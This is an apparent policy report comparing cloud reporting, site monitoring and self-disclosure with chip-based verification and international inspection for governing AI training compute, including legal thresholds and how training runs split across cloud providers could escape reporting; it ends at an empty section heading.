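# Coverage gaps of cloud reporting, site monitoring and self-disclosure compared with hardware-based verification of AI compute

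## The quick measures and the hardware-based regime

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware that developers need. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, so a government that knows where those chips are, and who uses them for what, knows a good deal about who is building powerful AI. It can learn some of this fairly soon through quick measures, which need no new chips and no treaty. Cloud providers can report their customers, officials can watch data centers from a distance, and developers can declare their own training runs. Hardware-based verification would take longer to set up. Chips would carry functions that report or limit their location or use, and foreign or international inspectors would check chips, data centers and chip factories in person.

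### Why governments count compute

Compute means the processing power used to train or run an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single sum or product of two numbers with a decimal point. A training run has a total number of FLOP, while a cluster, meaning a group of chips wired together to work on one job, has a speed in FLOP per second. People often confuse the two. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024), an otherwise clear introduction, describes the European Union's legal threshold as a number of operations per second, although it is a total number of operations.

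Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100, an Nvidia data-center chip, can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI work. A chip with twice that peak speed counts as two. Suppose a cluster of 25,000 H100-equivalents averages 40 percent of its peak speed because its chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At the resulting 10^19 FLOP per second, it reaches 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in most American rules, in about 116 days, and 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in under twelve.

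AI development also depends on data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those and send them across a border in seconds, whereas chips are physical objects. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why chips are suited to regulation: large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them; governments can deny people access to chips through export controls and licences; and computing operations can be counted. Very few firms make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use. A rule that binds a handful of companies can therefore reach most of the world's supply. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, and that there is less and less time to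 build verification into hardware.

The final step, from compute to capability, is the weakest. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and Ansari cites an estimate that the training compute of leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. But compute is a proxy, so a government that measures it still has to infer what a model can do.

### The three quick measures

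Cloud reporting requires companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers and report large uses. The provider already has most of the evidence because it needs the same records for billing. Ansari lists the type of chip, the chip-hours consumed, how the chips are connected, the power draw and the network traffic. The provider can collect all of this without reading a customer's code or data. Classifiers have used such signals to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Cloud reporting works only if the provider cooperates and the customer gives a true identity. The records cover only the provider's machines, so they miss anything customers do on their own chips or on another provider's.

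The nearest thing to cloud reporting in American law in December 2026 is an export rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. The rule took effect on November 19 and is meant to stop foreign customers from getting around chip export limits by renting the same chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Linked data centers count as one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s. The rule therefore applies to much smaller amounts of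 compute than the thresholds for training runs do, since 750 H100s at full speed would need more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The rule works through customer checks. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sellers must keep records of how the data center vets its customers and who owns them. If the data center will not supply this information, the seller must resolve that red flag before going ahead. The checks concern who is renting, so they do not show the government what the customer trained, and they do not apply to an American company renting chips in Texas.

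Site monitoring means finding data centers and estimating their size from registration, permits, power data and satellite images. Public officials, or anyone who can buy satellite images, can look for large buildings with a large electricity supply and a lot of waste heat. Registration and permits require the owner's cooperation, but satellite imaging requires no one's, so site monitoring is the only quick measure that can find a facility that both its owner and its host government want to hide.

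Power use gives a rough idea of scale. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to a figure Ansari quotes. That is an average of 150 kilowatts. The 25,000 chips in the example above would draw up to about 17 megawatts before cooling, more than a hundred times as much. Power use is weak evidence of purpose, however, because a climate simulation on the same machines could look much the same from outside. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms. Some governments are starting to ask owners directly. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

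Self-disclosure is a developer's own statement to a regulator or the public about a training run. The developer both observes the run and has to cooperate by reporting it, and the disclosure contains only what the developer chooses or the law requires it to write down. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The required contents include the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, and must send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. The required contents do not include the amount of training compute, although that amount determines whether the law applies.

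Governments that ask for compute figures largely take the developer's word for them. Ansari compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical means of checking whether reported figures were accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run. California's legislators seem to have noticed this problem, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to aim for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify.

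### On-chip mechanisms and international inspection

An on-chip mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) that reports or limits the chip's location or use. The chip is in effect the observer, and the signal might be a reply to a location check or a running count of operations. The signal is useful only if a distant reader can tell that it came from the real chip. Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from hardware about its identity or the software it runs, makes this possible. Chip makers must build the function in, and owners must either leave it alone or be unable to tamper with it unnoticed. Ansari rates on-chip operation counting as still needing research and development.

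Location checks are closer to use. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism against smuggling. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December 2026 that the act's last necessary backer in the Senate had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed that bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the act would accept facility inspections or company attestations as well as location signals from the chip. (A company attestation is a firm's written assurance, so it is a kind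 of self-disclosure, not cryptographic attestation.) Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version in which periodic on-site audits by themselves count as a "chip security mechanism". The Commerce Department could carry out a law written that way without requiring any new function on the chips.

International inspection means that foreign or international inspectors check chips, data centers and chip factories under an agreement. They can count the chips themselves and compare records with what the owner declared. The government of the country they visit has to sign the agreement and then let the inspectors in. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material. Bernabei and colleagues describe a counterpart for AI that would track the flow of chips worldwide and check that developers' use of them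 matches their claims. No such body exists, and the IAEA was slow to set up. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposals for international control in 1946 to the speech that opened serious talks, three more to negotiate the agency's statute, and another before it came into force.

### The thresholds and their legal status

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Four of them come up constantly.

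| Instrument | Threshold for total training compute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

President Biden's executive order went furthest towards combining the quick measures. Developers had to report training runs above the threshold, cloud companies had to verify the identity of foreign customers, and a separate duty covered very large clusters. The United States has had no federal equivalent since the order was revoked. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. This threshold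 does not rise automatically as typical training runs grow.

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and then signed the replacement, Senate Bill 8828. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the replacement as bringing the act into line with California's law. Like SB 53, the New York text (New York State Senate, 2026) counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Both laws also define a frontier developer as someone who has started such a run and intends to pass the threshold, so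 a company can be covered before the run is finished.

New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement that names the company, its main owners and its contact people. The state can fine them $1,000 for each day that they fail to file or to correct false information. Again, the statement does not have to include a compute figure. The act exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities and the state's own Empire AI consortium. It also defines the "person" who can be a frontier developer in terms of individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups, so a government agency training its own model would not seem to qualify.

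A federal law could still change this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but one of its two sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. The White House has also tried to override state AI laws, including through a Justice Department task force to challenge them. None of the main attempts was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

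### An easy run and five hard cases

Suppose a company in San Francisco rents 25,000 H100-equivalents from a single American cloud provider and trains a model on them for four months, using just over 10^26 FLOP. All three quick measures would catch this run. The provider knows the customer's name and has billed it for about 70 million chip-hours. The data center needed permits and a grid connection, and it is visible from orbit. The company has to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and it has commercial reasons to announce the model anyway. In December 2026, only self-disclosure is a legal duty that specifically concerns the training run, since no federal rule makes the provider report a domestic customer. But a government could add cloud reporting and site monitoring without any new technology.

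Other runs are harder, and five cases cover most of the difficulty:

- In state-run and in-house training, a government or company uses chips that it owns, so there is no cloud provider to report it, and the site may be an undeclared facility, one that its owner has not reported although the rules require it.
- In a split run, which the literature calls compute structuring, a developer divides one training run among several providers so that none of them sees its full size.
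- In decentralized training, a developer trains one model on chips at many separate sites joined by ordinary or long-distance networks, and no single building need look unusual.
- Some capable models need little training compute, for instance because they learn from the outputs of a stronger model, and their developers never reach a threshold that would oblige them to disclose anything.
- With inference scaling, a developer gets better results by spending more compute each time someone uses a trained model, and a threshold for training compute does not count that spending.

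In-house training, split runs and decentralized training all hide large training runs, so a better count of the world's chips should help at least somewhat. It would not help find a large run behind a model trained with little compute, because there is none. Inference scaling uses many chips, but they may be the same ones that serve ordinary customers in registered data centers, and knowing where they are would not reveal how much capability their owner gets from them.

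## Four views on how much the gaps matter

Nobody in this debate claims that cloud reporting, site monitoring and self-disclosure would catch every large training run. People disagree about whether the missed runs matter, and their answers depend on who they expect to hide them.

A cooperative firm follows a clear rule as long as compliance is fairly cheap. It may miscount or file late, but it does not try to deceive. An evasive firm breaks the rule when it thinks nobody will notice, perhaps by renting chips through a shell company or disguising training as other work. A state can do everything an evasive firm can, and it also employs professional hackers, can order its companies to pool their chips, and decides whether foreign inspectors enter the country.

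Some of the vocabulary comes from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a Google DeepMind language model. Shavit treats the developer as a "covert adversary", one who will "only seek to violate the rule if they can still appear compliant". *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Firms and states can both fall into any of these. A state that signs an agreement and secretly cheats is a covert adversary, and it still has to let inspectors in to appear compliant. Most forms of verification do little to constrain a state that refuses to sign, because it has no need to appear compliant.

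### Oversight through cloud providers

The argument for starting with cloud providers is that few companies are involved. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the United States require providers to check their largest customers, much as banks check account holders. A provider would identify the customer and its ultimate owner, keep records, and report anyone who fits a high-risk profile drawn up by the government. Customers far below a compute threshold would notice no change. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. An order for thousands of chips also usually goes through a sales team before any work starts, so the provider already knows about it.

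In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for providers, who would protect models from theft, keep records of use, check what customers tell the government, and cut off customers who break the rules. The checking matters most here, because a developer's own report could then be compared with the records of a company that had to bill for the same work. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably do this with techniques they already have. Providers can also switch off rented computing power in the middle of a run, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export.

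Banking offers a mixed precedent. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then caused a sharp rise in reports, but it also led more customers to try to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators must be willing to impose serious penalties. They also expect some developers to split their runs, as money launderers split deposits, and want providers to share information to catch these developers.

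This view assumes that firms will either cooperate or be deterred from evasion by the expense. Disguising a training run makes it less efficient, and Heim and colleagues suggest that the waste could deter many firms when a run costs tens of millions of dollars. They acknowledge that the assumption fails when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. Such firms have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", and regulators may need whistleblower schemes or direct inspections. This is a large exception because, by their account, the most advanced AI research takes place at or with the biggest cloud companies. Their plan for foreign governments is mostly diplomatic and could include a club of countries that get advanced chips in return for adopting the oversight rules. They leave verification between rival states to further research. The American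 executive order they hoped to build on has been revoked, so a new scheme would need another legal basis, but this does not affect their technical argument.

### Verification anchored in chips

Shavit starts with rivals who distrust one another. Every company or country in a race might prefer to test its systems for longer, or not to build some dangerous kinds of model, but may fear that the others are secretly going ahead. A written assurance does not help much, because a cheat would write the same one. Inspecting the building does not settle the matter either, because training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem, since the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long they run and how their owners arrange them.

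Shavit proposes taking evidence from the chips that did the work, in a scheme with three parts. Firmware on each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) held in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run and would have to show that the recorded training produces those weights. Countries that produce chips would track who owns them, so that nobody could build up a secret stock. To cheat, a developer would have to obtain untracked chips, tamper with the logs or forge the training record, and the scheme includes a check against each. If the scheme worked, inspectors could learn much more than they can from a bill for chip-hours, including what kind of data went into a model and how well it scored on agreed tests, while the developer kept its data and weights confidential.

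CNAS makes a more commercial case. Much of the technology is already in everyday use. iPhones refuse unauthorised apps, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. An AI chip could also have an operating licence, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. Without a current key, the chip would stop working. Export officials could then target particular users and uses, with less need for broad bans that hurt American chip companies. Tim Fist worked on both the CNAS report and *Governing Through the Cloud*, and a government could use both approaches.

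Later work has proposed more functions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that verifiably report how much compute a run used, how the cluster is set up and where it is. Such chips might also limit how many other chips they connect to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a three-part report for the British research agency ARIA, sets out a security system for frontier AI chips and how it might come into use.

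This view assumes that the adversary is an evasive firm or, for Shavit, also a state with its own hackers. Neither Shavit nor CNAS claims that today's chips are secure enough against such adversaries. CNAS notes that commercial security features do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, so even the chip-based scheme depends on inspectors examining a random sample of chips for signs of tampering. Shavit also raises the possibility that a chipmaker might work with the developer to hide a back door in the firmware, and offers no full solution. A government that makes its own chips would be well placed to arrange this.

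### Inspection, tracking and intelligence with existing hardware

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, says governments can verify AI development through hardware by controlling where chips go, changing how chips work, or both. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, would begin by controlling where chips go.

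Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet. But they argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centers, "can often substitute for these technical approaches". An inspector can count machines, follow cables and ask for records, and so learn some of what a chip would report. Governments could begin this work with chips already in service. This is a serious advantage because, as Shavit noted in 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that logging requires.

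Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked this approach into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training above one compute threshold and requires approval and monitoring above a lower one. Members would find existing chips, track new ones as factories make them, and monitor how the chips are used. Nobody could keep more than a small group of chips outside monitored facilities. The search would draw on sales records, mandatory reporting, power data, spies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to a suspect site requested by another party). Cloud providers' reports and satellite images would also be useful, but as leads for investigators.

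Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips from the start. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms later, so that owners could use their chips more freely with fewer visits. CNAS also expects better chips to reduce the need for inspections. The disagreement is over whether verification can start before chips have the new functions. Scher and colleagues think it can.

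The assumed adversary is a state that might cheat and expects others to. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of the options that draws on 18 expert interviews, states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them behind. Rivals have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections in arms control. For example, Shavit notes that under the START treaties, Russia let Americans randomly inspect its missiles in exchange for certainty about American ones. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, Washington and Beijing would not have to trust a neutral inspectorate, because each would also verify the other's compliance independently. The coalition would use export controls and sanctions against countries that stay out and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

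The plan's weak point is political. Scher and colleagues believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that governments lack the will. They also concede that inspections could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built before anyone can control it would plausibly cause human extinction. A government that thinks the danger is much smaller would probably not accept them, and might go no further than inspecting its own companies.

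### Doubts about compute as a handle

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks regulators are targeting the wrong thing. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that what people call AI is a product of computing devices, networks, data and software working together, and that "AI governance" is "just digital governance". Governing it would require control over data, the production and sale of chips, the internet, cloud companies and software. But states compete with one another, and none has authority over the whole system. He concludes that proposals of this kind tend to be infeasible, to require "extraordinary centralizations of power", or both. In a related paper, *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he uses three short case studies to argue that large-scale machine learning has existed since the rise of the internet and raised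 the same worries then. If he is right, closing a gap in cloud reporting would mostly create demand for another control.

Mueller's objection would hold even if training compute predicted capability perfectly. Other critics doubt that it predicts capability well enough to be a basis for legal duties. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, has made this argument against compute thresholds, and the philosopher Toby Ord has made a similar one about inference scaling.

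Much of the evidence for this view comes from people who favour compute governance. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models that need little compute already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, and that better algorithms may force regulators to lower their thresholds. Shavit warns that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues observe that the capability of models trained with a given amount of compute is rising quickly. They want to restrict some AI research for that reason, which Mueller could fairly cite as an example of controls on chips leading to controls on something else.

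Janet Egan, who helped write the proposal for customer checks, later co-wrote *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), which examines algorithms that let chips train a model together while exchanging less data. These algorithms make decentralized training more practical, even on machines contributed by many volunteers. Kryś and colleagues warn that this could make split runs more likely and make it harder for governments to detect a run or shut it down.

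Most of these doubts apply even when developers are honest. A cooperative firm could report its training compute exactly and still leave the regulator unsure what the model can do. Evasive firms and states make things worse, because any method that needs less compute also makes it easier to stay below a threshold. On-chip mechanisms and inspectors would count compute more accurately, but compute reveals less about capability each year. The best reply is that new capabilities tend to appear first in the largest runs. Shavit expects those runs, which give society the least time to adapt, to keep needing large numbers of chips that inspectors can monitor. Counting compute would then give society some time before smaller runs could produce the same abilities. How much time is uncertain, and the case for expensive verification depends heavily on it.

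### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and evidence can narrow them. Heim and colleagues think a developer would struggle to find enough large providers to hide a frontier run, whereas Shavit plans for several chip owners colluding. So it matters how many providers a developer would need to split a run across, and whether those providers may legally compare records. For state-run and in-house training, how much the gaps matter depends on whether anyone can find a site that its owner wants to hide and estimate its size. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on intelligence agencies for this.

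Decentralized training would undermine both customer checks and satellite images if many small sites could together train a model close to the frontier. It matters much less if they can only train models that are years behind. On self-disclosure, people disagree about how much to trust a statement nobody can check, and about how capable a model can become without reaching the disclosure threshold. Inference scaling and later rounds of training raise a similar doubt about how capable models that did reach it can become.

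The remaining disputes are about the slower tools. Advocates of on-chip mechanisms have to show what a chip could prove, against which adversary, and how long it would take to get enough of these chips into use. Advocates of international inspection have to show what inspectors could learn from existing hardware, and why the states that most need inspecting would let them in.

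## Cloud reporting and training split across providers

A cloud provider doesn't know what its customers rent from competitors, and a developer can exploit this by splitting a training run across providers. How well cloud reporting detects such runs depends on what each provider can see alone and on whether anyone is allowed to combine their records.

### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers, talked to some of them, and asked how easily a customer could falsify each kind of record that providers keep.

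| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | How a customer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Give false details |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours used | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Change how the job runs, probably losing speed |
| Machine readings | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Change how the job runs, probably losing speed |
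| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Nothing to defeat, since providers normally cannot look |

Billing records matter most for measuring compute. They list the type of chip, which determines peak speed, and the number of chips and hours, which together give chip-hours. The order also specifies how the chips are connected. A customer who wants 10,000 chips on one very fast network probably intends to train a large model, whereas the same number scattered in small groups suits many small jobs. Providers also meter data entering and leaving a cluster, which may show whether machines elsewhere took part in the same work.

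A provider can convert chip-hours into FLOP by assuming a typical utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips achieve) or by reading counters inside each chip that record how many instructions it has executed. Power readings are a rougher substitute because power use is not proportional to the work done. When a customer rents "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which the customer installs all the software, the provider probably has less access to the counters but still controls the network.

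Cloud reporting is weakest at establishing who the customer is. Egan and Heim propose that providers collect incorporation papers, directors' names and identity details for every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. Providers would check these against government registries and look for warning signs, such as money from an unclear source. Customers can still forge documents or hide behind a shell company, so a provider can be nearly certain that a customer used 20 million chip-hours but wrong about who that customer is.

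A provider also cannot tell what data a model was trained on without reading that data. President Biden's executive order had a separate reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a provider could not have checked compliance any other way.

### How reliable the classifiers are

Billing records show how much compute a customer bought, but not whether the customer used it to train a model, serve users or simulate the weather. Classifiers, programs that sort jobs into categories using hardware readings, are meant to tell these uses apart. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy for identifying AI training, but that figure comes from work on MIT's Supercloud computing cluster that measured something narrower.

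*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 3,430 hand-labelled jobs, run on a cluster whose machines had two Nvidia V100 chips each. The jobs trained well-known neural networks from ten families, mostly for analysing images. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) used seven readings from each chip, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They divided each job's readings into 100 or 1,000 time windows, calculated the average or the spread within each window, and gave the results to three standard kinds of classifier. The best one classified at least 95 percent of the test cases correctly, compared with 90 percent for an earlier method that used only a short stretch of each job.

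The classifier had to identify which neural network each job was training. Every job was AI training, so the experiment could not show whether the classifier can tell training from other kinds of work. The researchers also ran the jobs themselves and had no reason to hide anything. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 sets of chip readings. Weiss and colleagues seem to have split these sets, rather than the jobs, between the classifier's training and test data. Readings from two chips on the same job could then have ended up in both, which would have made the test easier.

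Heim and colleagues cite the 95 percent figure but caution that real customers use more varied software and hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high in practice. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a month, including ten training runs that it must report, and its classifier mislabels 5 percent of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six reports would be false alarms.

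The largest runs should be easier to recognise than the small jobs at MIT. Heim and colleagues expect them to keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular exchanges between machines and little internet traffic. They suggest that providers ask customers to declare what a large cluster is for, check the declaration with a classifier, and look more closely when the result is unclear. A customer could try to evade the classifier by using unusual number formats, adding outside traffic or leaving chips partly idle, but this would make the run less efficient. Splitting a run also changes its activity pattern, because the parts have to exchange updates over outside networks. Ansari notes that classifiers perform worse when developers spread training across providers.

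### One run at four providers

Suppose a developer needs 10^26 FLOP and its H100s run at 35 percent of peak speed. Each chip then does 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 1.26 × 10^18 per hour, so the run takes about 79 million H100-hours. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 36,700 chips. (Heim and colleagues give a higher figure for the same threshold: 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent, or about 130 million chip-hours. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, that would be enough for 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so they probably assumed a slower chip.)

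If the developer instead rents a quarter of the chips from each of four providers and divides the work equally, each provider bills it for about 20 million chip-hours, equal to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law requires providers to report only customers who pass 10^26 FLOP, the regulator receives no report, even though all four providers have kept accurate records and obeyed the rule. The developer still has duties under California's law because the whole run is over the threshold, but the regulator no longer has an independent record to check the developer's figure against.

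A developer could also split the run in time, using all 36,700 chips at one provider for about three weeks and then moving the partly trained model to the next. This is technically simpler, but easier to detect if providers estimate how fast a customer is computing as well as its total use, as Heim and colleagues propose. Each provider would then see a customer computing fast enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, even though the customer left after 23. If the four parts ran side by side, each provider would see only a quarter of that speed, and this check would miss the run. This is technically harder, but the low-communication training methods that Kryś and colleagues examine are making it more practical.

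The number of providers a developer needs is roughly the size of the run divided by the reporting threshold. Two would be enough for a run just over the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer would need more than ten, but they are considering a run about ten times the threshold. They reason that each new generation of models takes about ten times as much compute as the last, and that the Biden administration had set its threshold just above the existing models. Evading the threshold at that scale would be very hard, because training a model with 10^27 FLOP in 90 days would require each of eleven providers to supply more than 33,000 H100s without noticing anything odd. Splitting is therefore most useful for runs that only just exceed the threshold.

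Lowering the reporting threshold also makes splitting harder. If providers had to report every customer above 10^25 FLOP, all four in the example would report the developer, which would need at least ten providers to avoid being reported. But the regulator would also receive reports on many more customers who are doing nothing unusual.

### Putting the records together

Even with the lower level, the regulator would start with four separate reports of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would need both customer names and compute amounts to find that one customer had used 10^26 FLOP in total. Without names it could not connect the reports, and with names but no amounts it would learn only that one company rents from four providers, which is not suspicious in itself.

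That total is an upper limit on the size of any single run. It would be the same if the company had trained a dozen smaller models or spent half its chip-hours serving users. The regulator would have to ask the company for an explanation and then look for evidence that the four clusters worked together. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data each cluster exchanges and with which internet addresses. They expect this to be difficult unless the providers share information, and think a developer could probably disguise the traffic pattern.

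Matching names works only if the customer uses the same name with all four providers. An evasive firm could rent through four separate companies, and matching would then depend on ownership checks that trace them to the same people. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime in itself. Lawmakers could also make it a crime to split compute rentals to avoid reporting. Prosecutors could then bring a case without showing that the model was dangerous, though they would still have to find the developer.

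Sharing records between providers raises antitrust concerns. Several large cloud companies compete with their own customers in AI, and a shared list of large customers and their chip-hours would show them how fast their rivals are training. Egan and Heim cite a precedent from cybersecurity, where the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Egan and Heim want the two agencies to publish guidance for compute, and Congress could also protect the sharing by law.

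Two cloud providers could identify large customers they have in common by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries on both their lists while keeping the rest secret. The method needs the same identifier on both lists, so it does not help against shell companies unless the providers compare owners instead of account names.

Providers could also send their reports to a single government office, as banks do. This would avoid most of the competition problem, since the companies would not share information with one another. But the government would hold a record of who buys large amounts of computing power, and Egan and Heim expect a strong backlash from industry against any requirement that seriously reduces customers' privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.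 That would spare most customers, but it would miss the run in the example, because a customer with valid papers and 20 million chip-hours gives no single provider grounds for suspicion.

The least intrusive way to catch training runs split across providers is probably to require a routine report on every customer who buys more than a fairly low amount of compute. The report would give the customer's owners and chip-hours but no code or data. The list would be short at first, since few customers buy compute on this scale. It would grow as large training runs became more common, unless the government raised the threshold.

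### Data centers abroad

A developer can also split a run between countries. American regulators do not automatically see the records of a data center in Norway or Malaysia, but they may have authority over the company that runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how often this is so. Using public sources, it identifies 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. American companies operate only 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by value, while Chinese companies operate 5 percent by value. Among projects described as serving AI, the American share by value is 56 percent.

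The 48 percent figure is a rough estimate. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, and investment is only a proxy for computing power. Some governments deliberately under-report their projects, and Richardson and colleagues say that the gaps are largest for China. They could not identify any operator for 36 percent of the investment. Their definition of an operator also includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines, and so would not have a cloud provider's detailed usage records. Even so, American companies run enough of the large foreign sites that requiring those companies to report would extend coverage well beyond the United States. But the requirement would not cover about half of the foreign investment, or any firm or state that trains on chips it owns.

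Even when a government has authority over a company, the host country's law can conflict with its demands. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), even close allies may have laws that can compel companies on their soil to disclose data or change how they operate. The European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States over privacy, and Heim and colleagues expect similar challenges if Washington makes providers report on European customers. They suggest that providers could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would then share some of the information with Washington.

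Under that arrangement, a regulator trying to reassemble a split run would depend on other governments to pass on their parts. In banking, 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group. No similar system exists for compute, and rival governments would have good reason to distrust one, because a register of the world's largest AI customers would be valuable to any intelligence service that could read it. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and in 2022 the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts.

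### American rules on foreign customers

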